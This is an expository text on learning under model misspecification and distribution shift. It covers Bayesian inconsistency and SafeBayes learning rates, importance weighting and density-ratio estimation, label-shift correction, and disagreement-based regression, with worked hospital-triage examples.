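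With squared loss and straight lines, we can at least determine where the errors fall. The excess risk of any line over the best one equals the mean squared distance between the two lines, so every nearly optimal line makes nearly the same errors. But nobody chose where those errors fall. In the x² example, the fifth of inputs nearest the ends accounts for 54% of the squared error. Suppose a forecaster models the error as normal with the best-fitting variance, 4/45, and reports 95% prediction intervals of ±0.58 around the line. These intervals contain 95.8% of the labels, slightly more than intended, but they miss every label whose input is within 0.042 of either end. Coverage therefore falls if deployment brings more inputs from those regions.

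### How a posterior can settle on bad models

A Bayesian analyst keeps all the models instead of choosing one. The analyst gives each model a prior weight, multiplies it by the probability the model assigned to the observed labels (its likelihood), and rescales the results to sum to 1. These new weights form the posterior distribution, and the analyst uses them to average the models' predictions.

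In well-behaved classes with few parameters, the posterior converges to the same parameter values as maximum likelihood. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this result to Robert Berk's 1966 work and explains that the posterior is centred correctly but has the wrong width. For large samples, the width matches the usual formula instead of the sandwich formula. A 95% Bayesian interval for the slope in the x² example therefore contains 2 in only about 88% of samples, and more data does not improve that percentage.

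A posterior can also put nearly all its probability on one model for no good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider two models of a fair coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%. Both models are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more, and the odds are then over a million to one in favour of one model.

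Grünwald and Langford proved that a posterior can go on preferring bad models forever when a much better one is available. In one version of their construction, a single good classifier errs on 20% of examples, while infinitely many bad classifiers each err on 35%. Every bad classifier is right on the same random 30% of examples, the easy ones, and on the rest each is right or wrong as if by its own coin toss. The prior weight of the k-th bad classifier falls roughly as 1/k. To turn classifiers into probability models, Grünwald and Langford assume that each errs at an unknown rate that doesn't depend on the input.

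The classifiers are easiest to compare in bits. A classifier's score is log₂(1/prior weight) plus log₂(1/likelihood), and the classifier with the lowest score has the highest posterior weight.

- The good classifier errs on about 20% of n training examples. Its likelihood costs 0.722n bits, since −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.722. Its prior weight costs a fixed number of bits, which soon becomes negligible.
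- Any given bad classifier gets every training example right with probability 2^(−0.7n). Among roughly the first 2^(0.7n) of them, one probably has a perfect record. Its prior weight costs about 0.7n bits and its likelihood almost nothing.

Since 0.7 is less than 0.722, the lucky bad classifier is more probable than the best one, and the gap grows with the sample size. The lucky classifier keeps changing, but its error rate on new examples is always 35%. When the best classifier has an error rate of 20%, the construction works for bad classifiers with error rates up to 36%. A small modification extends it from the single most probable classifier to the full posterior average.

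With the same data and weights, an algorithm that minimises the Occam's razor bound finds the good classifier. The bound on that classifier's error approaches 20%, while the bound for the lucky classifier is √(0.7 × ln 2 / 2), or 49%. The sample therefore contained enough information to find the good classifier, and the Bayesian calculation failed because none of the probability models was exactly right. If one had been, the posterior would have concentrated on it.

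The example needs an infinitely complex class and a prior that decreases slowly. If the prior weights fall as 1/k², the argument no longer works when the best error is 20%, and when the best error is 5%, the example can raise the Bayesian error only to about 7%. Grünwald and Langford also concede that Bayesians had mostly used this way of turning classifiers into probabilities for classifiers with real-valued outputs, not yes-or-no ones.

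### The same failure in linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017, published version) produced a similar failure with a much more ordinary method. They simulated data with 50 independent normal features. Only the first four affected the label, each with a coefficient of 0.1. For a randomly chosen half of the examples, they set all features and the label to exactly zero. The other half had noise with variance 1/20. The Bayesian model averaged over linear regressions on the first p features, for p from 0 to 50, and assumed the same noise variance everywhere, so the model class contained the correct regression function and was wrong only about the noise.

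The posterior moved to regressions with far too many features, even though the zero examples lie exactly on the true line. Up to about 100 examples, the squared error was roughly three times that of the best model in the class. The posterior eventually recovered, but much later when the class allowed 100 features. The extra features did no harm when the noise assumption was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but did not prove, that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many features.

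When the analyst averages many overfitted regressions, nearly all of them predict zero at the zero examples, so the average is sharply concentrated there. Elsewhere their predictions differ, so the average is spread out. The average therefore approximates the uneven noise, which no single model in the class can do, and achieves a lower log loss than the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. By about 90 examples, the lead was so large that it would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the model and prior had been right. This is enough for an analyst who only wants low log loss, but it does not guarantee low squared error, because low log loss implies low squared error only for individual members of the class, and the average is not a member.

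Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose the data to make Bayesian inference fail. When they gave the easy examples a little spread, the effect shrank but did not disappear. They also cite a preliminary report of the same overfitting on real data (daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London), though this is thin evidence of how common the problem is.

### Lowering the learning rate

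The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

generalised posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In the coin example, η = 0.1 reduces odds of a million to one to four to one. In the classification example, η = 0.5 halves the penalty for the good classifier's errors, to 0.36n bits. That is now lower than the lucky classifier's penalty, which is still 0.7n bits, and lower than the smallest penalty for any bad classifier, which is about 0.45n bits for one that makes some errors in training.

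There is a general reason why this works. Write θ* for the closest model in the class, and define a new class of distributions

p_η(x, y | θ) = P(x, y) · [ p_θ(y|x) / p_θ*(y|x) ]^η.

Grünwald and van Ommen show that in their setting, if η is small enough, the total probability is at most 1 for every θ, and any shortfall can be assigned to an outcome that never happens. At θ = θ* the bracket equals 1, so the new class contains the true distribution P. Its ordinary posterior equals the generalised posterior of the old class, because the factors that do not involve θ cancel. The usual theorems for correct models therefore apply. Learning is slower by a factor of about 1/η, so the best η is close to the largest safe one.

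That largest safe rate depends on the unknown P. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tries a grid of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the examples in order, computes the generalised posterior from the earlier ones, and records the expected log loss of a single model drawn from that posterior on the next example. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total loss. Scoring single models is essential, because scoring the prediction averaged over the posterior would reward hypercompression and pick a rate close to 1. For the same reason, choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods failed badly in the experiments. SafeBayes did nearly as well as standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong.

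The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete than these results suggest. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that the learning rate it chooses depends on the order of the examples, even when that order is arbitrary. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the ratio between any two models' probabilities is bounded, which is false for regression with normal noise. The theorem applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes instead of the final posterior.

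Other methods choose η so that Bayesian intervals have their stated coverage. In the x² example, no single rate does this for both the slope and the height of the line at x = 1. The slope needs η = 7/11, or about 0.64, to have the sandwich variance, while the height needs η = 1 because its usual variance and sandwich variance agree. Jewson notes that this problem holds in general, and describes methods that adjust the shape of the likelihood instead. Even for a single purpose, no method for choosing η is clearly best. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method handled severe misspecification in every case, although one that aims directly at coverage tended to achieve it.

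Coarsening, proposed by Miller and Dunson, leads to a similar formula. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses the probability that the model would generate exactly the observed data, while coarsening uses the probability that it would generate data within some distance of them. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) explains that the result is approximately a generalised posterior when the distance is KL divergence. The analyst must then choose the distance instead of η. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Lai et al. (2026) found that coarsening was robust in many of their experiments but failed in some simple ones. They also found that choosing the distance can require running the whole computation dozens of times.

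Lowering the learning rate η also doesn't help when the closest model is unsuitable for the task. For example, the closest normal regression predicts the mean of y, but minimizing absolute error requires the median. The analyst can replace log loss in the posterior with the loss that matters, but a posterior built for one loss may be poor for another. If the aim is to understand the data, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend treating a learning rate well below 1 mainly as a warning that the model needs changing. In their regression example, the natural change would be to let the noise variance depend on the input.

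## Reweighting training data to match deployment

The best straight line for y = x² depends on where the inputs lie, so a line fitted to training inputs is usually not the best one for deployment. Under covariate shift, an analyst can often correct for this without any deployment labels, by giving more weight to training examples of the kinds that are more common in deployment. The method rests on the change-of-measure identity behind the density-ratio bound. With w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

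R_Q(f) = E_P[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ].

The bound came from replacing w(x) with its largest value, C. In importance weighting, the learner instead keeps the individual values and picks the model with the lowest weighted training loss, (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). In the triage example, the weighted training error is 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%. This equals the deployment error, which the bound only limited to at most 28%.

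### When the weights matter

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when weighting helps a model fitted by maximum likelihood. In large samples, weighting by the density ratio is best if the model class is wrong, and equal weights are best if it is correct.

A correct model has the lowest expected log loss at every input, so it has the lowest average loss however the inputs are distributed. Unweighted fitting therefore converges to it, provided the training inputs are varied enough to determine the parameters. When the model is wrong, reducing its errors at some inputs means increasing them at others, so the best fit depends on how common each input is.

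When training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the line fitted to y = x² is y = 2x − 2/3. If the deployment inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, the density ratio is 2 above 1 and zero below it, so weighting discards the lower half of the data. The weighted line is y = 3x − 13/6. Its mean squared error in deployment is 1/180, against 4/45 for the unweighted line, sixteen times as much. The unweighted line's error was also 4/45 in training, so anyone who monitored only the error would see no change and could not tell that a much better line was available. If the class had included parabolas, both fits would have been y = x².

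Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result for correct models to finite samples. They proved that the unweighted fit's excess deployment loss is of order

Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / n,

where I_P and I_Q are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data with inputs from P or from Q determine the parameters. Once n is large enough, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For linear regression on d independent standard normal features, a shift of length a in their mean raises the trace from d to d + a². With ten features and a shift of length 3, it rises from 10 to 19, so the analyst needs about twice as much data as without the shift.

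When the model is wrong, Ge and colleagues prove a similar bound for the weighted fit, but it requires a bounded density ratio, and they show it to be optimal only in specially constructed cases. They also suggest that large modern models are "approximately" correct, which would make equal weights the sensible default, but their theorem does not establish that equal weights suit such models. It assumes that the data determine every parameter, which is generally false for large neural networks. They also cite a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for more flexible, kernel-based classes, even when the classes are correctly specified.

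### The price in variance

With unequal weights, a few examples count for a lot and the rest for little, so the fit is noisier. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) measures the loss with Kish's formula for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the triage example, 800 of the 1,000 training patients have weight 0.375 and 200 have weight 3.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,562.5, so n_eff is about 390. This is a rule of thumb, and it is too high for estimating the error rate. The 1,000 weighted patients give only about as precise an estimate as 280 labelled deployment patients would, because the classifier's mistakes are most variable in the group with the large weights.

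In large samples, n_eff is about n / E_P[w²], which is at least n/C and can be much larger. For example, recording the heart condition in group B doubles C but reduces n_eff only from 390 to 315. It also corrects the weighted error from 15.5% to the true 22.5%.

Averaging the weights over similar inputs has the opposite effect. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this by computing the ratio in a learned, lower-dimensional representation of the inputs, and proves a faster rate of convergence. The representation has to keep whatever matters for the label. In group B, when the heart condition is recorded, the weights are 7 for patients who have it and 2.625 for the rest. Averaging them over the group gives 3.5, which brings n_eff back to 390 but also brings back the wrong answer of 15.5%.

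The variance can also be unacceptably high. In the ten-feature regression, E_P[w²] is e⁹, or about 8,100, so 8,100 weighted examples count as roughly one. The unweighted fit needed only twice as much data, so weighting would be a serious mistake if the linear model is right.

### Estimating the ratio

In practice, w usually has to come from data too. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing works badly, because small errors in a small denominator become large errors in the ratio. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) instead estimated the ratio directly in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*.

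The domain classifier from the two-sample test gives one direct estimate of the ratio. If an analyst trains it on equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, and it gives input x a probability d(x) of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is the odds, d(x) / (1 − d(x)). The correct probability is about 27% for group A, which gives a ratio of 0.375, and about 78% for group B, which gives a ratio of 3.5. A classifier can guess the source correctly most of the time and still give poor weights if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

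Another method, least-squares importance fitting, finds the function s that minimises E_P[(s − w)²]. Expanding the square gives E_P[s²] − 2E_P[s·w] plus a constant, and by the change of measure, E_P[s·w] equals E_Q[s]. The analyst can therefore minimise E_P[s²] − 2E_Q[s], which requires only inputs from P and Q.

Using an estimate ŵ in place of the true ratio w adds error. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the gap between the true deployment risk and its weighted estimate into E_P[(w − ŵ)·ℓ] and sampling error. More labelled data shrinks only the sampling error. For 0-1 loss, the first term is at most the average absolute error of ŵ. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that uncertainty in ŵ also affects prediction sets built with such weights.

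Flexible ratio estimators generally converge more slowly than 1/√n, and the fitted model can inherit the slower rate. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, reduce this problem with a second, flexible model f̂ of the label. To fit a simple model g, they minimise the sum of two averages:

- over training examples, ŵ(x) · [ (y − g(x))² − (f̂(x) − g(x))² ];
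- over deployment inputs, (f̂(x) − g(x))².

If f̂ is right, the expected value of the bracket does not depend on g, so errors in the weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the two terms containing f̂ cancel on average, and the weighted risk remains. The method therefore needs only one of the two estimates to converge to the truth. To reduce bias further, Kato and colleagues estimate f̂ and the weights on different examples from those used to fit g. The method is useful only if there is a reason to want the simple model, since otherwise a good f̂ could make the predictions.

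### Unbounded ratios

An unbounded ratio does little harm if large weights are rare enough. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) gives an example in which the training inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the deployment inputs follow a gamma distribution with mean 2, and w(x) = x. C is infinite, but E_P[w²] is 2, so weighting only halves the effective sample size.

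Xu and colleagues prove nearly optimal rates for neural networks that estimate the density ratios used as weights. They also give conditions under which an unweighted fit is good enough. If large weights are exponentially rare, the unweighted fit's error in deployment is at most its training error times a multiple of log n, plus a small remainder. For ratios that grow faster, such as those between two normal distributions with different means, the factor still grows more slowly than any power of n. In their simulations, unweighted fits sometimes beat weighted ones even when the weights used the true ratio. These results help only when the error against the true function shrinks towards zero. With a wrong model class it doesn't, and the shift can amplify the error that remains.

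Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, handle unbounded ratios in three steps. They first estimate the relative ratio

φ = w / (αw + 1 − α),

which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q and cannot exceed 1/α. They then cap the estimate and convert it back to w. The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. With α = 1/2, φ = 1.98 corresponds to w = 99, and φ = 1.99 to w = 199.

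Liu and colleagues prove near-optimal rates for the resulting regression if there are enough unlabelled inputs. For a moderately smooth ratio, the number required from each distribution grows as n^1.5, where n is the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require about 32,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, or a million for the roughest ratios covered. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the true function lies in the model class, which leaves open the misspecified case, where weights are most useful.

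*Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for boosted decision trees. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) reports simulations in which a conventional estimator usually failed to identify which terms belonged in an unbounded ratio, even with large samples, while a modified one succeeded.

### Inputs that never occurred in training

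None of these methods helps with deployment inputs that lie outside the training distribution, such as people over 25 in the employment example. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with a simulation that estimates a function at two points, using a training sample and a deployment sample. More training data improved the estimate at the point that both distributions covered. At the point that only the deployment distribution covered, combining the samples did no better than ignoring the training data.

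The weights of the training examples may give no sign of this. Suppose, as before, that 1% of deployment patients are of a kind absent from training and the rest are unchanged. Every training patient then has weight 0.99, and n_eff is the full 1,000. To find the new patients, an analyst has to check the deployment sample, where a good domain classifier would give them a probability near 1 of coming from deployment.

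*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) concludes that a guarantee for such inputs must come from outside the training data. A physical law or new labels might supply it.

### Correcting for changed label frequencies

Under label shift, the right weight for an example with label y is w(y) = q(y)/p(y). The hospital knows p(y) but has no deployment labels to estimate q(y) from. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) recovers q(y) from the classifier's predictions. Since P(x|y) is fixed, the classifier flags the same share of urgent patients as before, and the same share of non-urgent ones.

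Suppose 20% of training patients were urgent, and the classifier flags 80% of urgent patients and 5% of the others. Its training error is then 8%.

1. On held-out training data, tabulate predictions against labels (the confusion matrix). Here 16% of patients are urgent and flagged, 4% urgent and missed, 4% non-urgent and flagged, and 76% non-urgent and not flagged.
2. Count the flags in deployment. Say they have risen from 20% of patients to 27.5%.
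3. Solve for the weights. The flagged patients give 0.16·w₁ + 0.04·w₀ = 0.275, and the others give 0.04·w₁ + 0.76·w₀ = 0.725. The solution is w₁ = 1.5 for urgent patients and w₀ = 0.875 for the rest.
4. Multiply by the old frequencies. The urgent share is now 1.5 × 20% = 30%, somewhat more than the 27.5% whom the classifier flags.
5. Retrain with these weights, or adjust the existing predictions. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, multiplying the odds by 1.5/0.875 is enough. A patient with a 40% probability of being urgent now has one of 53%.

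This works even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as it distinguishes the classes. With 1,000 deployment patients, the estimated urgent share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but the error would be about 16 points if the classifier flagged 50% of urgent patients and 40% of the others. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues accounts for this by dividing by the square of the confusion matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The method also requires every label that occurs in deployment to occur in training.

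*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes some alternatives. One tabulates predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, another penalises weights far from 1, and a third estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. The maximum likelihood version treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones, so it depends on good calibration.

All of them can fail without warning. If the urgent share stays at 20% but the false-alarm rate doubles to 10%, the flagged share rises to 24%, and the corrected estimate of the urgent share is 25.3%. That estimate is wrong but plausible. A violated assumption is apparent from the equations only when their solution is impossible, such as a negative weight.

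Continuous labels, such as the length of a hospital stay, are harder. The relation to solve is

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy,

so the ratio for inputs is a blurred version of the ratio for labels, and the analyst has to undo the blurring. If five-day and six-day stays look identical at admission, no quantity of unlabelled admissions will reveal a shift from one to the other. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, get round this by assuming that w has no component that the inputs cannot reveal. They then prove the first explicit finite-sample rate for estimating w in this setting, n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where a larger ι means a smoother ratio, and show that it is the best possible under their assumptions.

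A regression weighted by this estimate can be as accurate as ordinary kernel regression, but with ι = 1, the number of labelled training examples used to estimate the ratio has to grow as the square of the number used for the regression. Liu and Guo call this condition "somewhat stringent". Earlier work had either assumed that the ratio was known or proved only that its estimate would eventually converge.

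### Choosing how much to weight

If the labels in the fitted-line example have noise with variance σ², the unweighted line's error exceeds that of the best line for deployment by 1/12 from being fitted to the wrong inputs, plus about 2σ²/n from sampling. The weighted line avoids the 1/12 but uses half the data, so its sampling error is about 4σ²/n. Weighting therefore gives a lower error once n exceeds roughly 24σ², which is 24 examples if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 600 if it is 5. If the model class were correct, the unweighted line would not have the 1/12 error, and weighting would only increase the sampling error.

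So an analyst should first check the residuals on held-out training data, and leave the data unweighted if they show no pattern and the sample is large enough to reveal one. If the model class is clearly wrong and n_eff is still large enough, full weighting makes sense. In between, the analyst can weight partially by raising w to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half gives the triage groups weights of 0.61 and 1.87. The hospital would then train for a mix with 43% in group B, compared with 20% under no weighting and 70% under full weighting, and 1,000 patients would count as about 750. The analyst can also cap the largest weights, and *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* sets the cap by fixing the smallest acceptable n_eff in advance.

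Analysts usually choose the power with Shimodaira's information criterion or by importance-weighted cross-validation, which measures the weighted loss on held-out examples. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that picking a single power ignores uncertainty about which is right, and averages over several fits instead. Analysts most need weighted cross-validation when the weights are uneven, but it is also least reliable then, because uneven weights make the validation loss noisy as well as the training loss.

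Some failures can be detected without deployment labels. If the training distribution covers every deployment input, correct weights average 1 over it, and the weighted training average of any feature should match its deployment average. Enabe and Provasi build both conditions into the training of their ratio estimator. A very small n_eff also signals a problem. In the engineering benchmark, n_eff fell to 33 on air-quality data, and the weighted method could give an answer for only 32% of the deployment points.

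None of these checks detects a change in the relation between inputs and labels. When Enabe and Provasi tested their bound on real data, it held less often than promised in one case, and the failures correlated with the size of the label shift. The hospital that never recorded the heart condition would also see nothing wrong, although its weighted error is 7 points too low. With labels for about 230 deployment patients, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy.

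## When a wrong model class meets changed inputs

Reweighting requires a sample of deployment inputs, but a hospital may have to choose its model before seeing any of the new patients. If its model class is wrong, the density ratio can multiply the resulting error, and more training data does not help. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification and devised a method that prevents it when the class is only slightly wrong.

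Write f*(x) for the average label at input x, which for yes-or-no labels is the probability of a yes. Amortila and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- f* is the same under P and Q.
- The density ratio is at most C.
- Some model f̄ in the class is within ε of f* at every input.

The learner has no other information about Q. To keep the proofs simple, the class H is finite, and labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1. A model's error is its mean squared distance from the truth, E_Q[(f − f*)²], which excludes label noise. The error of f̄ is at most ε² under any input distribution, so the shift would do little harm if the learner found f̄.

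### How much error ERM can add

For ERM with squared loss, Amortila and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[(f̂ − f*)²] ≤ C · [ 3ε² + (56/3) · ln(|H|/δ) / n ].

With unlimited data, the limit improves slightly, to Cε². ERM then finds the model with the lowest training error, which is at most ε² because the class contains f̄. Since the density ratio is at most C, the test error is at most C times the training error. If the class is correct, ε is zero and the bound goes to zero as n grows.

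Amortila and colleagues also show that the limit of Cε² for ERM can't be improved in general, by constructing a case with only two models that comes arbitrarily close to it. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, training inputs in this case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and deployment inputs between 0 and 0.01. Every label is a fair coin toss, so f* is 0.5 everywhere. The shift is like moving a model trained on general hospital admissions to a clinic for a condition that 1% of those patients had.

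The good model predicts 0.55 for everyone. The bad model is exactly right for 99% of training patients and badly wrong for the rest. The table shows two versions of the bad model.

| Model | Prediction for the 1% | Prediction for the 99% | Training error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.55 | 0.50 + 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Bad | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.16 |
| Bad, near the limit | just under 1 | 0.50 | just under 0.0025 | just under 0.25 |

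If the bad model is wrong by z on the 1%, its training error is z²/C and its deployment error is z². ERM selects it whenever z²/C is below ε², so z can be anything up to √C · ε, which is 0.5 here. The deployment error can therefore be up to 0.25, which is very poor for a predicted probability, since predicting 0.5 for every patient never gives a larger error.

More data makes ERM more likely to choose the bad model. In the version that predicts 0.90, ERM chooses it about two-thirds of the time with 1,000 training examples and 95% of the time with 13,000. Those 13,000 examples include about 130 patients with the rare condition. About 65 of them are urgent, while the bad model predicts 117. This is more than enough data to reject the bad model, but ERM still chooses it because a small improvement on each of the other 12,870 patients outweighs a large loss on the 130.

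Importance weighting would fix this by giving all the weight to the 1%, but it needs deployment inputs. Amortila and colleagues also consider two alternatives that don't need them. The star algorithm, which can mix two models from the class, would average the good model with the bad one near its limit. The average predicts about 0.775 for the rare condition, and its deployment error is about 0.076, thirty times that of the good model. The other alternative, minimising the largest gap between a prediction and a label, fails when labels are noisy. If a quarter of some type of patient is urgent, the correct prediction of 25% has a largest gap of 0.75, so minimising the largest gap gives a prediction of 50% instead, with a largest gap of 0.5.

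Amplification also arises in reinforcement learning, to which Amortila and colleagues apply their method, and in text generation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) and *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) study how it grows with sequence length in text generation.

### Disagreement-based regression

The bad model wins by being slightly better on a great many inputs. Disagreement-based regression, the method that Amortila and colleagues propose, ignores such small differences. It compares two models f and g only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. The filter W_fg(x) is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere, and the algorithm chooses

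f̂ = argmin over f of max over g of (1/n) Σ W_fg(xᵢ) · [ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ].

For each candidate model f, the algorithm looks at the patients on whom f and another model g clearly disagree, and finds the g that improves on f most, measured as f's loss minus g's. It then picks the f for which this largest improvement is smallest. Subtracting g's loss matters because each pair of models is compared on different patients, and some kinds of patient have much noisier labels than others.

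With ε = 0.05, the recommended threshold is 3ε = 0.15. The good model and the bad model that predicts 0.90 differ by 0.05 on 99% of training inputs, so the filter drops those inputs. On the remaining 1%, they differ by 0.35, and the bad model's squared error is higher by 0.16 − 0.0025 = 0.1575. With enough data, the algorithm therefore picks the good model.

To prove that this works in general, let L̂(f, g) be the average in the formula above and L(f, g) its expected value under P. Swapping f and g changes only the sign of each.

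1. **Non-negativity.** Wherever f differs from f̄ by at least τ, f is at least τ − ε from the truth, while f̄ is at most ε from it. The squared error of f is therefore higher by at least (τ − ε)² − ε² = τ² − 2τε, which cannot be negative if τ ≥ 2ε. So L(f, f̄) ≥ 0 for every f, and L(f̄, g) ≤ 0 for every rival g. With unlimited data, no rival improves on f̄.
2. **Concentration.** If τ ≥ 3ε, the variance of each example's contribution to L̂(f, f̄) is at most 12 · L(f, f̄), so the sampling noise shrinks along with the difference to be estimated. Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter bounds on an average when the variance is small, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, L(f, f̄) ≤ 2L̂(f, f̄) + s for every f at once, where s = (80/3) · ln(|H|/δ) / n.
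3. **Comparison.** The algorithm minimises the largest improvement by any rival, so that maximum is no larger for f̂ than for f̄. For f̄ it is at most s/2, by non-negativity and concentration. Therefore L̂(f̂, f̄) ≤ s/2, and applying the concentration inequality once more gives L(f̂, f̄) ≤ 2s.

To get from there to a bound on deployment error, split the inputs by how wrong f̂ is. Where f̂ is within 4ε of the truth, its squared error is at most 16ε² whatever Q is. Everywhere else, f̂ differs from f̄ by at least 3ε, so the filter keeps the input. The squared error there is ε² plus an excess, and the average excess under P is at most 2s. Since the excess is never negative, the shift can multiply its average by at most C. Altogether,

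E_Q[(f̂ − f*)²] ≤ 17ε² + 2C · s.

C now multiplies only the part that vanishes as the sample grows. For C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 17 × 0.0025 = 0.0425, compared with 0.25 for ERM.

By the same argument, the share of training inputs on which f̂ is wrong by more than 4ε shrinks to zero. ERM doesn't guarantee this, because the bad model stays wrong by 0.4 on 1% of the inputs.

### When the guarantee is useful

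ERM's limit is Cε², so a limit of 17ε² is an improvement only if C exceeds 17. In the triage example C was 3.5, or 7 after the hospital recorded the heart condition, so ERM has the better guarantee in both cases. The factor of 17 is an upper bound, and the method may do much better, as it does with the two models above. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the factor to 10 by setting τ = 2ε, but the part that depends on the sample size then shrinks like C/√n instead of C/n. They do not know the smallest achievable factor.

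A useful bound can also require many training examples. With 1,000 candidate models, C = 100 and 95% confidence, the proven bound falls below 0.25 only after more than 250,000 examples. The constants are probably larger than necessary, but no method can avoid the proportionality to C/n in general.

The bound is also useful only if the class is close to correct. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for everyone guarantees a squared error of at most 0.25, and 17ε² is below that only if ε is less than about 0.12. If the true share of urgent patients jumps by 30 percentage points at some age, and every model in the class varies smoothly with age, then no model can stay closer than 15 points to the truth on both sides of the jump. In that case ε is at least 0.15, and the bound is no better than the one for predicting 0.5 for everyone.

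In practice, ε is probably unknown. Amortila and colleagues therefore run the comparison at a series of thresholds, each double the one before. At each threshold they keep every model whose largest improvement by a rival is close to zero. They then find the smallest threshold for which at least one model remains there and at all larger thresholds, and return such a model. The guarantee is nearly as good as if they had known which threshold in the series to use. However, doubling makes the guarantee looser. In the example, the series skips from 0.125 to 0.25, so the limit rises from 0.0425 to (0.25 + 0.05)² + 0.05² = 0.0925.

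Computation is the most serious practical obstacle. A hospital with 1,000 fitted models could compare all 500,000 or so pairs, but a neural network's weights can take far too many values to compare every pair. The filter also makes the objective discontinuous and non-convex, so the usual gradient methods do not apply directly. Amortila and colleagues write that the method does not appear to be tractable. They leave a more efficient version to future work, leave infinite classes and other loss functions open, and report no experiments.

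### Closeness at every input versus closeness on average

The argument depends on f̄ being close to the truth at every input. Suppose instead that the class is close only on average under P, meaning that some model in it has a mean squared error of ε² in training. Then the class might contain only a bad model that predicts 1 for the rare condition and 0.5 for everyone else. Its training error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so on average it is as close as the good model was. A learner that has to output a member of the class must output this one, and its deployment error is 0.25. Amplification is therefore unavoidable for every such learner. This example does not cover learners that may output a model from outside the class.

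Closeness at every input is much harder to check than closeness on average. Held-out training data can give a fair estimate of a model's average error, but they contain too few patients of any one kind to show that the error is small for every kind. Support for closeness at every input therefore has to come mostly from theory. Amortila and colleagues point out that mathematical results on what neural networks can approximate usually measure the error at the worst input. Those results require assumptions about the true function, such as smoothness, which an analyst has to defend.

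Sometimes the shape of the models prevents amplification. A straight line, for example, cannot be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one small region, as the bad model was. Take y = x² again, with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. The line with the smallest worst-case error is y = 2x − 1/2, which is off by at most 0.5, so ε² is 0.25. ERM returns y = 2x − 2/3, which is off by at most 2/3, at the two ends. Its squared error is therefore at most 0.44, or about 1.8ε², for any deployment inputs between 0 and 2, however large C is.

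Richer classes allow more amplification, but often much less than the general bound allows. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) notes that the error at a single input can grow in proportion to √d for linear models with d features when the data are collected adaptively. For some classes of kernel models, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, it proves that the growth is only logarithmic or a power of a logarithm when the data are i.i.d. An analyst with a well-understood class should look for such a result before using the factor C.

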